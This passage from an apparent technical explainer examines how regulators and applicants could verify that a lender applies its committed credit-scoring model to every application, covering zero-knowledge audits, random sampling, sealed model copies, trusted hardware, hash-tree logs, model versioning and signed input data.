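Equal error rates don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose the cutoffs approve 80% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, among both men and women. If 90% of men and 80% of women would repay, the lender approves 75% of the men and 70% of the women. The certificate therefore depends on the proof about the gap, whatever method produced the cutoffs.

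Phase 2 covers the live decisions, and it involves no zero-knowledge proof at all:

1. The applicant and the lender jointly generate random bits r, as in the coin toss at a distance.
2. She sends her data q, with her signature on q and r.
3. The lender checks her signature, computes the result o, and returns it with its own signature on q, r and o.
4. She checks the lender's signature and sends the auditor the hash H(q ‖ r ‖ o).

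The auditor can't learn anything from the hash as long as r is too long to guess. The lender's signed reply is a receipt for the data submitted and the decision returned. If the lender later changes Ana's debt band in its records, the altered record will no longer match the hash, and Ana can produce the lender's signature on the true data. If Ana tries to frame the lender by sending a hash of a decision she never received, she will have no signature to support it.

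Phase 3 is the audit, which takes place later and doesn't involve the applicants:

1. The lender commits to its record of every decision.
2. It proves that the demographic parity gap across all these records is below the public limit.
3. The auditor picks an equal number of decisions at random from each group.
4. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model gives the recorded result and that the record matches the applicant's hash.

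The order matters because a lender that knew the sample in advance could correct those records and leave the rest false. Uddin and colleagues drew a sample of 32,768 US mortgage applications using a fixed, published string. That was adequate for a demonstration, but a real lender could have worked out the sample beforehand. They propose taking the string from a public source of fresh randomness, but have not yet built this into their system.

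In phase 1, the lender chooses its own test records and could pick ones that make the model look fair. Measuring the gap on real applicants in phase 3 also closes this loophole. An auditor who only wants to check that the lender applies the same model to everyone could skip measuring the gap and sample from all applicants without knowing their groups.

OATH's proofs are interactive and convince only the auditor who takes part, so an applicant doesn't get a proof file that she can check or pass on.

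### What an OATH audit costs

The applicant's exchange with the lender took about 0.23 seconds in tests on a laptop. Most of that was communication time, so the total hardly varied with the model. For logistic regression, certification took between 10 and 157 seconds, depending on the number of test records. An audit of 7,600 sampled decisions took about 83 minutes, most of it spent on matching records to hashes rather than on the model.

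Franzese and colleagues estimate that auditing the largest network they consider, which has 42.5 million parameters, would take 9.7 seconds per decision, compared with 535 seconds to prove a decision individually. The 9.7 seconds is an average over a million decisions. The lender would prove the model's output on 10,358 test records and 7,600 sampled decisions, which would take about 112 days of computing in total. If the same work covered only 100,000 decisions, the average would be close to 97 seconds.

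*FairZK* (2025) reports proving the fairness of logistic regression models 96 to 161 times faster than OATH when both methods run on the same proof software. This speeds up certification, but not the checks on individual decisions.

The case for sampling is weaker for an ordinary credit model than these comparisons suggest. At about 0.65 seconds per decision, the laptop could check a million logistic-regression decisions in roughly seven and a half days, so a lender that can spare that much computing time doesn't need to sample.

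### The soundness theorem and its assumptions

Suppose that a dishonest lender changes some results or records, and that the demographic parity gap the auditor measures differs by ε from the gap an honest lender would have shown. If the auditor checks ν decisions in each group, then

P(caught) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

Changing one result moves a group's approval rate by at most one divided by the size of the group. To shift the gap between two groups' approval rates by ε, the lender must therefore alter fractions of the two groups' results that add up to at least ε, so the altered fraction is at least ε/2 in at least one group. One random check in that group misses an altered result with probability at most 1 − ε/2, and ν checks all miss with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^ν.

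With 3,800 checks in each group, a lender that distorts the gap by one percentage point escapes with probability of at most 5 in a billion. For half a point the bound is 7 in 100,000, and for a quarter of a point it is just under 1%. (One sentence in the paper attaches the first of these figures to 1,000 checks per group, for which the formula gives 0.7%.)

The theorem limits how much the lender can distort the fairness gap, but not how many applicants it can treat irregularly. If the lender wrongly refuses 500 women and wrongly approves 500 other women, the women's approval rate doesn't change, so ε is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing about those 1,000 decisions. The random checks may still find one of them, but the chance depends on how many decisions the lender altered.

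The guarantee also rests on three assumptions about the people involved:

- No two of the lender, the auditor and the applicants collude. Franzese and colleagues justify this by the legal penalties for collusion between regulators and companies, but favouritism usually involves an applicant. If the manager and Ben agree to record his income band as 5 instead of 4, Ben signs the false data and sends the matching hash. His score is then 13, and every check succeeds.
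- Someone has authenticated the applicants beforehand. Otherwise the lender could invent thousands of them with easy files, improving the measured gap and making its altered decisions a smaller share of the total.
- Applicants submit truthful data. The protocol leaves this to other safeguards, such as legal liability for false loan applications.

An applicant also needs a signing key and software that sends the hash. If the lender's app handles both, she has to trust the lender again. The audit covers only people whose hashes reach the auditor, so it can't detect missing applicants.

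### How many random checks are enough

To find out how well sampling supports uniformity, it's better to count altered decisions than changes in the gap. If a fraction f of results differ from those of the committed decision function, k random checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^k. To catch at least one with 99% probability, the auditor needs

k ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f)

For f = 1%, that is 4.605 / 0.01005 = 458.2, so 459 checks are enough. The number is almost the same whether the lender has 100,000 applicants or 100 million.

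Rare deviations are much harder to find. Suppose 40 decisions in a million deviate and the auditor samples k decisions without picking any twice. The sample misses all 40 with a probability of about (1 − k/1,000,000)^40. Setting this to 0.01 gives k/1,000,000 = 1 − 0.01^(1/40) ≈ 0.109, or about 109,000 checks. If only one decision deviates, the auditor has to check 99% of the million to have a 99% chance of finding it.

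| Altered decisions in a million | Checks for a 99% chance of catching one | Chance of catching one with 7,600 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 459 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | about 4,600 | 99.95% |
| 40 | about 109,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 990,000 | 0.8% |

If an auditor checks a random 7,600 of a million decisions and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that no more than about 600 results were altered. This is evidence that the lender applied the model to nearly all applicants, but not that it applied it to all of them, and a few targeted exceptions would be hard to catch this way.

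Sampling can detect abuses that statistics miss. In the earlier example of 400 women scored by a harsher model, about 15,000 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 120 extra refusals. One failed check is enough, because a lender has no innocent explanation for a result that its committed function doesn't give.

Drawing equally from each group makes alterations easier to catch when they affect a small group. Suppose that all 40 altered decisions concern a group of 50,000 within the million. Placing 3,800 of the 7,600 checks in that group raises the chance of catching at least one from 26% to 96%. Repeated audits also help, but more slowly. If a lender alters 40 of its million decisions each year and faces a yearly audit of 7,600 checks drawn at random from all of them, it has about a 78% chance of being caught within five years, by which time it has altered 200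 decisions.

Proofs on request are a better defence against targeted refusals. If each of 40 wrongly refused applicants has a one in ten chance of asking the lender to prove her result, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one will ask. But Ben won't ask for a proof of his undeserved approval, so the auditor still has to check decisions at random, or check them all, to catch favours.

### Sealed copies and re-running

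A sealed copy of the model removes the need for proofs. The lender deposits the model, or only a commitment to it, before making any decisions. If a dispute arises, a regulator or court opens the copy and runs the disputed application through it again.

Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. A court could later order the lender to disclose the file. In Ben's case, the regulator would check the list (4, −3, 2, 10) and the random string against the commitment, score Ben's data, get 9, and see that the lender should have refused Ben under its own rule but approved the application.

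A lender that deposits only a commitment keeps the model file to itself, which protects the model, but the lender could lose the file. The regulator would then know that the lender had failed to produce the file it committed to, but not whether it had cheated or been careless. Kroll and colleagues point to a US court rule. If a party deliberately fails to preserve electronic records in order to keep them from the other side, the court may presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. Depositing the file itself avoids the problem, but the regulator then has to guard many lenders' trade secrets.

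Re-running avoids most of the work described in the previous section. The lender doesn't have to write a circuit, convert decimals or generate proofs, and the method works for any kind of model. The forest of 128 trees whose proofs took 0.42 seconds per applicant runs in about 2 milliseconds without them, so a regulator could re-run a million decisions in around 40 minutes. At that speed, the regulator can check every decision in the lender's records and has no reason to sample.

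But those records have to be genuine, and the method depends on three other things as well.

The lender must keep the inputs to re-run a decision, and US law already requires much of this. Under the federal rule, which BankersOnline reproduces, a lender must keep the application and any other recorded information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or generally 12 months for business credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* accepts photocopies and microfilm, so a lender can comply with records that no program can read. To make its decisions re-runnable, a lender has to save the exact numbers its software received, and for a 30-year mortgage it may want to keep them well beyond 25 months.

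The software must be reproducible, so the regulator needs the same program, libraries and rounding. Even the order of additions can change a borderline result. If the software makes random choices, Kroll and colleagues recommend generating them all from one recorded seed, so that a reviewer can replay the decision. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) adds that when a language model chooses its words partly at random, its sampling settings and the exact state of the random number generator must also be recorded. The seed alone is enough only if the generator restarts from it under a fixed algorithm.

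Someone must also have legal access to the model. An applicant can't open the copy herself, so she has to persuade a court or regulator to do it. Bank examiners may have less trouble. Uddin and colleagues describe banks giving their supervisors validation reports and, fairly often, model weights and customer data. They worked from supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced in April 2026. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

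The re-run is only reliable if the records are genuine. The manager could raise Ben's recorded income band from 4 to 5 after approving him, and the re-run would then agree with the approval. To prevent this, someone other than the lender needs a record of what Ben submitted. The receipts and hashes from OATH's second phase would serve as that record, unless Ben colluded with the manager.

### Trusted hardware

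Trusted hardware is a processor that isolates a computation and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program it ran. It encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's operating system and owner can neither read nor change the computation.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) designs such a system for a funding agency whose applicants would game its scoring model if they could see it. A lender is in a very similar position. When the protected program starts, the processor hashes the code, model weights, scoring rules and security settings into one value, called the measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The agency has already published the approved hashes in a public append-only log, whose past entries cannot be changed without detection. For each application, the protected program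 signs a bundle containing the measurement, hashes of the submitted file and the result, and the time.

In a lending version, the applicant's software would check four things:

1. The signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer and covers a fresh random number that she chose, so it isn't an old statement reused.
2. The measurement matches the published program, which independent experts have reviewed.
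3. The statement names the commitment that the lender published for everyone.
4. The hashes match the data she sent and the result in her notice.

Checking the commitment links the signature to the committed model. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected program hashes the weights once, when it starts, and every later signature refers to that hash. Because a competitor could guess a small credit model from a hash of the weights alone, the lender's program should load both the model and the random string r, recompute com, and put com in each statement. As a useful precaution, the protected program in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's hash with the published one and stops if they differ.

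Trusted hardware runs at close to normal speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) puts the slowdown for language models at 4% to 10% on Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that Nvidia's newer chips lost 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. All of these losses are far smaller than the 180-fold overhead of proving a forest's decisions.

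Secure hardware can also run the kinds of models that lenders use. *Secure Collaborative Training and Inference for XGBoost* (2020) describes a system that trains and runs boosted trees on such hardware, and the paper's acknowledgements list gifts from Capital One and Scotiabank, among others. Lenders that buy access to a large provider's language model have fewer options. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon rent out suitable machines but don't offer attested answers through their main AI services, and estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

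The weakness of secure hardware is that it requires trust in the manufacturer. Anyone who obtains a signing key, or finds a flaw that lets them forge attestations, can make a different model look like the committed one. In October 2025, researchers defeated the protections of current Intel and AMD processors, SecurityWeek reported. In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed a way to forge AMD attestations without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

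Intel and AMD responded to the October attack by saying that their products aren't designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and fears other tenants. It's a serious gap here, because a lender running its own servers has physical access to the machine whose signature the applicant relies on. The lender should at least run the model in a data centre it doesn't control. AMD also says in its *TDXRay* notice that it doesn't promise to stop known side-channel techniques, which infer secrets from how a program behaves. Such a leak would mainly endanger the model's secrecy.

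Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same computation on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each person can rely on whichever they trust. This makes forgery harder but makes the model more likely to leak, because an attacker needs to break only one of the systems to expose it. Uddin and colleagues, who chose zero-knowledge proofs for their own design, concede that trusted hardware is faster and simpler to deploy. They regard the choice as a policy decision about whether to trust hardware vendors.

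### Choosing and combining the checks

| Method | Who needs to be trustworthy | What a successful check shows | Cost | When cheating comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for every decision | The independent reviewers of the circuit | The committed function gives this result on this data | About 180 times a normal run for a forest, plus the circuit | When a proof fails or doesn't arrive |
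| Random sample (OATH) | The auditor, and applicants who don't collude | Nearly all recorded results match | A few thousand proofs per audit, plus certification | At the next audit, if the sample includes an altered decision |
| Sealed copy | The regulator or court, and whoever vouches for the inputs | Every re-run result matches | Storage and a normal run of the model | After a complaint, examination or lawsuit |
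| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer, and whoever has access to the machine | The committed model produced this result | Usually 1% to 20% extra running time | At once, unless someone has forged the attestation |

For a bank that already opens its models to examiners, a sealed copy with independently held receipts is probably the best value. Its main drawback is that applicants must rely on the examiners to check. If applicants need to check for themselves, the realistic options are trusted hardware or a proof for every decision. The proof is affordable for a model of ordinary size.

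These checks can also be combined. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes random audits of language-model services, in which trusted hardware re-runs selected requests to detect whether the provider has substituted a smaller model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashes of the model's intermediate results, so a customer can have trusted hardware recompute a few stages instead of the whole run. Trusted hardware could re-run a lender's sealed copy of its model in the same way, and the regulator would learn which decisions matched without seeing the model.

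Sampling can also back up trusted hardware. A lender can sign every decision in the hardware, so that applicants can check their answers immediately, and also prove a random sample of 7,600 decisions per million. Someone who forged the signatures on 1,000 altered results in a million would still have a 99.95% chance of being caught in the audit.

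## Covering every applicant and every version of the model

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and gives an auditor 990 valid proofs, all against one commitment. The auditor can conclude that one model produced those 990 results. But the lender could have scored the other ten applicants with a harsher model, or discarded their applications, and the 990 proofs would still verify. Better cryptography doesn't help, because each proof covers one application and contains no information about how many others there were.

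A dishonest lender has several ways to exploit this:

- It can leave applicants out of its records.
- It can invent applicants. Suppose 10,000 women apply and the lender approves 4,500 of them, or 45%, compared with 60% of men. If it adds 3,750 invented women and approves them all, the recorded rate for women becomes 8,250 out of 13,750, which is 60%, and the demographic parity gap disappears.
- It can show different commitments to different people. Ben's friend the manager could give him a commitment to the altered list of weights, and Ben's proof would verify against it.
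- It can count on applicants not checking.

### A log built as a hash tree

An append-only public log deals with part of this. When an application arrives, the lender adds an entry containing a receipt number and a hash. The hash is computed from the applicant's data, the receipt number and a long random number that the applicant chose. When the lender decides, it adds a second entry with the same receipt number, the model version, a commitment to the result, and the proof.

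As in a commitment, the random number protects the hash against guessing. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, rejected plain hashes of email addresses for a public log of encryption keys because the addresses could be guessed. The random number also stops the lender from showing one entry to two applicants with identical files.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify a log that arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. With four entries e₁ to e₄, the lender computes

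a = H(0 ‖ e₁), b = H(0 ‖ e₂), c = H(0 ‖ e₃), d = H(0 ‖ e₄)

g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)

root = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h)

and signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. The prefixes 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Suppose Ana's application is e₃. To prove that the tree includes it, the lender sends her d and g. She computes c from her entry, then h from c and d, then the root from g and h, and compares the result with the signed root. If her entry weren't in the tree, the lender would have to find hashes that combine with it to produce the signed root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. In a log of a million entries, this inclusion proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

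A consistency proof shows that the lender has only added entries to the log. If the log held three entries yesterday, its root was H(1 ‖ g ‖ c). The lender sends c, d and g as the proof. Anyone can then rebuild yesterday's root from g and c, and today's from g, c and d. If the lender had altered e₂ overnight, g would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

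Neither proof shows that the log is complete. An applicant whom the lender never entered has no effect on the tree at all.

### Inconsistent views

The design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates that browsers use to check which cryptographic key belongs to a website. An authority that issues a certificate submits it to public logs. Each log immediately returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

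Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can maintain two trees and show them to different people. Each tree is internally correct, and every proof from it verifies. A lender could likewise show one tree to the auditor and another to Ben. People could detect this by comparing the signed roots they have received, which developers call gossip. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove that the operator cheated. But Laurie and colleagues leave gossip undefined and treat each log as a trusted third party.

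Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) reports that no browser is known to have implemented gossip, partly because browsers have no ordinary way to find one another. Browsers also don't check inclusion by default, because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. Chrome instead requires timestamps from two or three logs and compares a small sample with Google's own records, so its users rely on Google.

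Loan applicants have an advantage over browsers because the lender already knows who applied and can send the inclusion proof with the decision without reducing their privacy. But finding one another to compare roots is no easier for applicants than for browsers.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposed a remedy that doesn't need gossip, in which independent organisations called witnesses sign each new root. In a typical arrangement, a witness remembers the last root it signed and signs the next only after checking a consistency proof between them. The applicant's software rejects any root without enough witness signatures. With five witnesses and four signatures required, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. The scheme works only if applicants and auditors rely on the same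 witnesses. The signatures also need dates, because otherwise the lender could hide recent entries by showing an auditor an old root.

A witness never sees an applicant's data, so a regulator or consumer group could serve as one cheaply. The shared infrastructure is still immature. Transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, lists test witnesses and describes a production witness as still in preparation.

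Honest operators also produce inconsistent logs. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log. In four cases a log signed inconsistent roots, and in six it issued timestamps for certificates it never added. The causes included a key reused for a test log and a botched database recovery. Ayer attributes only one failure to a security compromise. O'Brien's *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (2021) describes a log that had to close because one bit flipped in a stored hash. According to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, Chrome treats nearly every incident as intentional because it cannot distinguish accidents from misconduct.

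A technical fault at a lender would also look like cheating, so the lender should follow Ayer's main recommendation and issue a receipt only once the entry is in a signed, stored tree. Ayer gives this advice to operators of certificate logs, which can hold tens of millions of entries, so a lender with a few thousand applications a day should be able to do the same easily.

A lender that publishes only its model commitment, and changes it once a quarter, doesn't need a tree. A regulator can post the commitment on its website, where everyone sees the same one.

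### Missing and invented applicants

A receipt lets an omitted applicant complain. In OATH, applicants get a receipt with their decision, so an applicant whom the lender ignores never gets one. The lender should instead sign a receipt as soon as someone applies, giving the receipt number, the time and the hash of the applicant's data. The applicant can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the lender can't produce one, the signed receipt is evidence against it.

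Most applicants won't check that the log includes their application. If the lender omits five applicants and each has a one in ten chance of checking, there is only a 41% chance that at least one will check. Software on applicants' phones could check automatically, or applicants could send copies of their receipts to an auditor, who would compare them all with the log.

Someone other than the applicants can also verify every proof in the log. The digit recogniser's proof takes 6 milliseconds to verify and occupies 10 kilobytes, so a million proofs like it would take 100 minutes to verify and occupy 10 gigabytes. Each applicant must still confirm that the hash matches the data she sent and that the committed result matches her notice.

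This monitoring needs a permanent staff. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling log incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). No organisation in lending has a comparable job.

Receipts don't expose invented applicants, because there is no real person to complain. An auditor can instead pick log entries at random and contact the people listed. In the example above, 27% of the women in the log don't exist, so a random sample of 15 women has a 99% chance of including at least one who was invented. The auditor has to verify identities independently, since a lender could hire people to answer the phone as the invented applicants.

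Independent counts can reveal applications missing from the log even when applicants have no receipts. A credit bureau records lenders' requests for files, and a partner that passes on applications, as Apple's Wallet app did for Goldman Sachs, can count them. If the partner counts 12,400 applications and the log has 12,150, the lender has to explain the missing 250. Matching individual records is better than comparing totals, because one invented applicant can offset one omitted from the log.

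### Mortgage data as a denominator

A federal filing already provides much of the list for US mortgages. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report each application for a covered loan, even those they refuse and those that applicants withdraw or leave incomplete. A full record has roughly a hundred fields, including the outcome, the applicant's income, race and sex, and the property's location. The public version omits exact dates, credit scores and the loan's unique identifier, but regulators receive them and could match each record to a log entry.

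The lender compiles this filing itself, so it could omit the same applicant from both the log and the filing. The filing still helps, because a false one exposes the lender to penalties and examiners can compare it with loan files. Uddin and colleagues propose that a bank commit to all its loan records when it files, so that it can't remove records later.

The data also have gaps. Under the thresholds that applied in 2025, a lender had to report only if it had made at least 25 fixed-sum mortgages, or opened at least 200 home-equity credit lines, in each of the two previous years. Very small banks and banks without an office in a metropolitan area were exempt. The filing leaves out temporary construction loans, loans on vacant land, home-improvement loans not secured on a home, and people who only ask about a loan. It has no field for the version of the lender's own model, so it can help show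 who applied but not which version the lender used.

No federal law requires a similar public record of every application for other consumer credit, such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Congress wrote the 1975 law to reveal whether lenders were neglecting particular neighbourhoods, a concern specific to housing. Federal rules also generally forbid lenders to ask about race or sex outside mortgage lending. Large banks file detailed monthly reports on their card accounts with the Federal Reserve, but these leave out refused applicants, who have no account.

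### A precedent in secret court orders

American courts have a similar problem with electronic surveillance. A judge can order a technology company to hand over a suspect's data and seal the order, and courts often forget to unseal it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public log for these orders. The judge posts a commitment to each order and the date on which the seal expires. The investigating agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order, and the company does the same for the data it supplies. The public can see that an order exists without learning whom it concerns, and can ask for the order when the seal expires.

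In their prototype, a proof was 287 bytes, and the simplest kinds took a few milliseconds to verify. With this design, an institution can commit publicly to confidential decisions using modest computing resources, but it relies on the judges to post every order. In lending, the entries would be made by the lender, which is the party under suspicion.

Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot make a log match real events, so they rely on someone else seeing each event. If the agency sends a request that differs from the one it logged, the company can report it. If the agency and the company collude, both can stay silent, and the last safeguard is a judge who checks the log before admitting the data as evidence.

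A wrongly refused applicant knows what happened and has a reason to report it, like the company that sees a false request. But Ben and the manager both benefit from keeping quiet about an undeserved approval, as in the collusion. Under a rule modelled on the judge's check, courts could refuse to enforce a loan unless it had both a log entry and a valid proof. That would give the lender a strong reason to log every approval, but it would probably require new legislation.

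### Retraining, live tests and different products

Lenders retrain their models as borrowers' behaviour changes, test new ones on a share of live applicants, and use different models for mortgages and credit cards. A claim of "one model for everyone" would therefore be false for almost any large lender, even an honest one.

A more realistic standard is uniformity within a version, period and product. Every applicant for a given product in a given period gets the result of the version that a committed rule assigns to them. The lender logs its versions before they start:

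| Version | Product | Applications received | Share of applicants | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Card | 1 March to 31 May | 100% | com₇ |
| 8 | Card | From 1 June | 90% | com₈ |
| 9 | Card | From 1 June | 10% | com₉ |

When a lender replaces one version of its model with another, the date it receives an application must determine which version applies, not the date it makes the decision. Suppose version 8 replaces version 7 on 1 June and lowers the required score from 10 to 9. Ben applies on 31 May and scores 9 under both versions. If the decision date determined the version, the manager could hold his application overnight and approve him with a valid proof. Using the date of receipt, which the first log entry fixes, prevents this.

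From 1 June, the rule also needs a random number to choose between versions 8 and 9. This can come from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. The rule combines the receipt number with the first beacon value published after the receipt enters the log, so the manager and Ben can't control the assignment, even if they work together. With only a secret key held by the lender, the manager could tell Ben which random number to submit. Two applicants with identical files may still get different answers, but they have the same chance of each version.

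When the rule for assigning applicants to model versions depends only on the product, the date and the beacon, anyone can work out the right version from the log. If the rule depends on private data, as when a lender sends applicants with little credit history to a separate model, the circuit must also check the assignment. It must do so too when a rule steers applicants from one product to another.

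Each proof must name the assigned version, because a lender that proved only that some listed version gave the result could pick whichever version suited it. Frankle and colleagues also built proofs that hide which of up to 1,000 earlier commitments a record matches. Hiding the match protects secrecy in surveillance cases, but here it would let the lender make that choice undetected.

Very frequent updates make the claim meaningless, because each version covers so few applicants. With a million applications a year, a lender that updates quarterly has about 250,000 applicants per version. Daily updates reduce this to about 2,700, and hourly updates to about 114. If the lender has ten products with two test versions each, daily updates leave about 137 applicants per version. A lender that changes its model every 30 seconds has about one applicant per version, so it could give each applicant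 a different model and every proof would still verify.

If a lender changes versions often, a manager could tell a friend to apply during the hour when a lenient one is in force. Setting a minimum period for each version in advance makes this harder. The lender should also publish how many applicants each version handled, and prove what share of them would have got a different result under the previous version. Frequent updates matter little if that share is 0.1%, but at 20% the timing of an application matters a great deal.

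A model that learns continuously can't meet a minimum period between updates. The lender could instead commit to the update procedure and prove that each version follows from the last. This limits the lender's freedom to write special versions, but the lender still chooses which repayment records enter the training data.

### The full claim and its assumptions

With all these parts in place, a lender could support the following claim:

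"For this product and period, the log contains every application we received, exactly once, and each result is what the assigned version gives on the recorded data."

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The assigned version gives each result | A valid proof for every application in the log | The cryptography is sound and the circuit is correct |
| Everyone checks the same log | Witness signatures on every root | Enough witnesses are honest, and applicants and auditors rely on the same ones |
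| No application is missing | Receipts and outside counts, matched to the log | Someone other than the lender has a record of each application and reports a mismatch |
| No applicant is invented or entered twice | Unique receipt numbers and random identity checks | The auditor can recognise a false identity |
| The recorded data and results are the real ones | Applicants' receipts and notices | Applicants or their software compare them, and don't collude with the lender |
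| The lender did not tailor a version to a person | Advance entries, minimum periods and applicant counts | Each version covers many people, and the beacon is unpredictable |

The assumption that no applications are missing is the hardest to satisfy. A mortgage lender can support it with its federal filing, receipts and outside counts. A card lender has only receipts and whatever counts its partners and credit bureaus keep, so for cards "every applicant" can mean only those whose applications were recorded by someone other than the lender.

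## The data that go into the model and the human decisions around it

A valid proof shows that the committed decision function gives result y on recorded data x. It doesn't show that x describes the applicant truthfully, or that the lender acted on y.

Ana's data, (5, 3, 1), gave her a score of 13, so she got a card. If her credit bureau had mixed a stranger's loan into her file, raising her debt band from 3 to 5, she would score 20 − 15 + 2 = 7 and the lender would refuse her. Its proof for (5, 5, 1) would still verify. Ben scores 9, and the lender's proof that its model refuses him also verifies, but the manager then approves him by hand.

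### Wrong data from a genuine source

Errors in credit files are common. In a nationally representative study by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, 20% of consumers disputed an error and had at least one credit report changed as a result. Many of the changes did not affect the person's credit score. NCLC's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), a brief from a consumer advocacy group, cites the same study as finding that one person in 20 has an error serious enough to cause a refusal or a higher price. The brief's examples include mixed files, debts run up by identity thieves, and living people whose files list them as dead.

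Features can be wrong even when the credit file is correct. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, a national credit bureau, the company put test code on a live scoring server on 17 March 2022. The server then calculated some date-based features from a fixed date instead of the current one. Until 8 April, Equifax sold lenders wrong scores and, in some cases, wrong features, which could distort other companies' scores too. By its own count, it scored more than 600,000 people at least 10 points too low. Equifax accepted the order without admitting the findings. It has also agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the same error, while denying wrongdoing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026).

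A lender that used those scores could have proved all its decisions. Its applicants could not have caught the error by checking x, because much of a lender's data comes from a bureau and the applicant never sees it. The lender therefore has to give each applicant a copy of the bureau data it used.

Even an applicant who spots an error may struggle to correct it. The CFPB found that Equifax processed about 765,000 disputes a month. In the vast majority, it accepted the answer of the company that had supplied the disputed information, without any review.

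### Signed data inside the proof

A digital signature can establish where data came from. The bureau signs the file with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the file since. Let d be the signed file, a the applicant's own answers, P the data preparation and M the rest of the decision function. The lender's statement becomes

"I know M, P, r and σ such that com = Commit(M, P; r), σ is the bureau's valid signature on d, and y = M(P(d, a))."

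The circuit should also check that d names this applicant and that the bureau signed it recently. Otherwise the lender could use another person's genuine file, or an old one.

Signed data would stop a fraud that the audits described earlier missed. When the manager and Ben agreed to record Ben's income band as 5 instead of 4, every check passed. If the circuit accepted an income figure only with the employer's signature, they would also need the employer's help.

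Midnight's *ZK Loan DApp*, a teaching example for blockchain developers, demonstrates the technique. A bank-style provider signs a borrower's credit score, monthly income and length of employment, along with a hash of the borrower's public key. The borrower's computer generates a proof, and the circuit checks the signature and determines which loan tier the borrower qualifies for. The public ledger receives only the loan's status and amount. In the example's tests, the program rejects credit data altered after signing. The example is not evidence that lenders use the method. Developers run the signing server themselves, so no real bureau vouches for the data.

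A valid signature does not guarantee that the signed data are correct. If Equifax had signed its wrong scores in March 2022, the signatures would have been valid. What the source signs also matters. Equifax has said that the information in the underlying files did not change, so a lender that took signed files and computed the features in its own circuit, instead of relying on signed scores, would have avoided the mistake.

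Signed data can also be incomplete. Ben could submit a genuine payslip and leave out the bank account from which he repays a second loan.

### Proofs about web sessions

Banks and employers often show people their data on a website without signing it. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, prevents outsiders from reading or altering the page on the way. But Ana's browser and her bank's server share the secret keys that TLS uses, so she could write a false balance and authenticate it exactly as the bank would. Her record of the session is therefore not evidence to anyone else of what the bank sent.

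Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, found a way round this that requires no change to the bank's server:

1. Ana and a verifier jointly open a connection to the bank. Each holds only a share of the key that authenticates messages. To the bank, this looks like an ordinary visit.
2. Ana logs in and requests her page. She and the verifier compute the request together, without the verifier learning her password.
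3. The bank replies. Ana commits to the encrypted reply, and only then receives the verifier's share of the key.
4. Ana proves in zero knowledge that the reply contains what she claims, such as a monthly salary of at least $5,000.

Ana can't forge the reply, because she doesn't have the complete key when she commits to it. In tests between distant machines, opening the connection took 2.85 seconds, the request 2.52 seconds, and the proof 3 to 13 seconds. The proof must also establish where on the page a figure appears. Otherwise, if the same page showed a $5,000 credit limit, Ana could present that as her salary.

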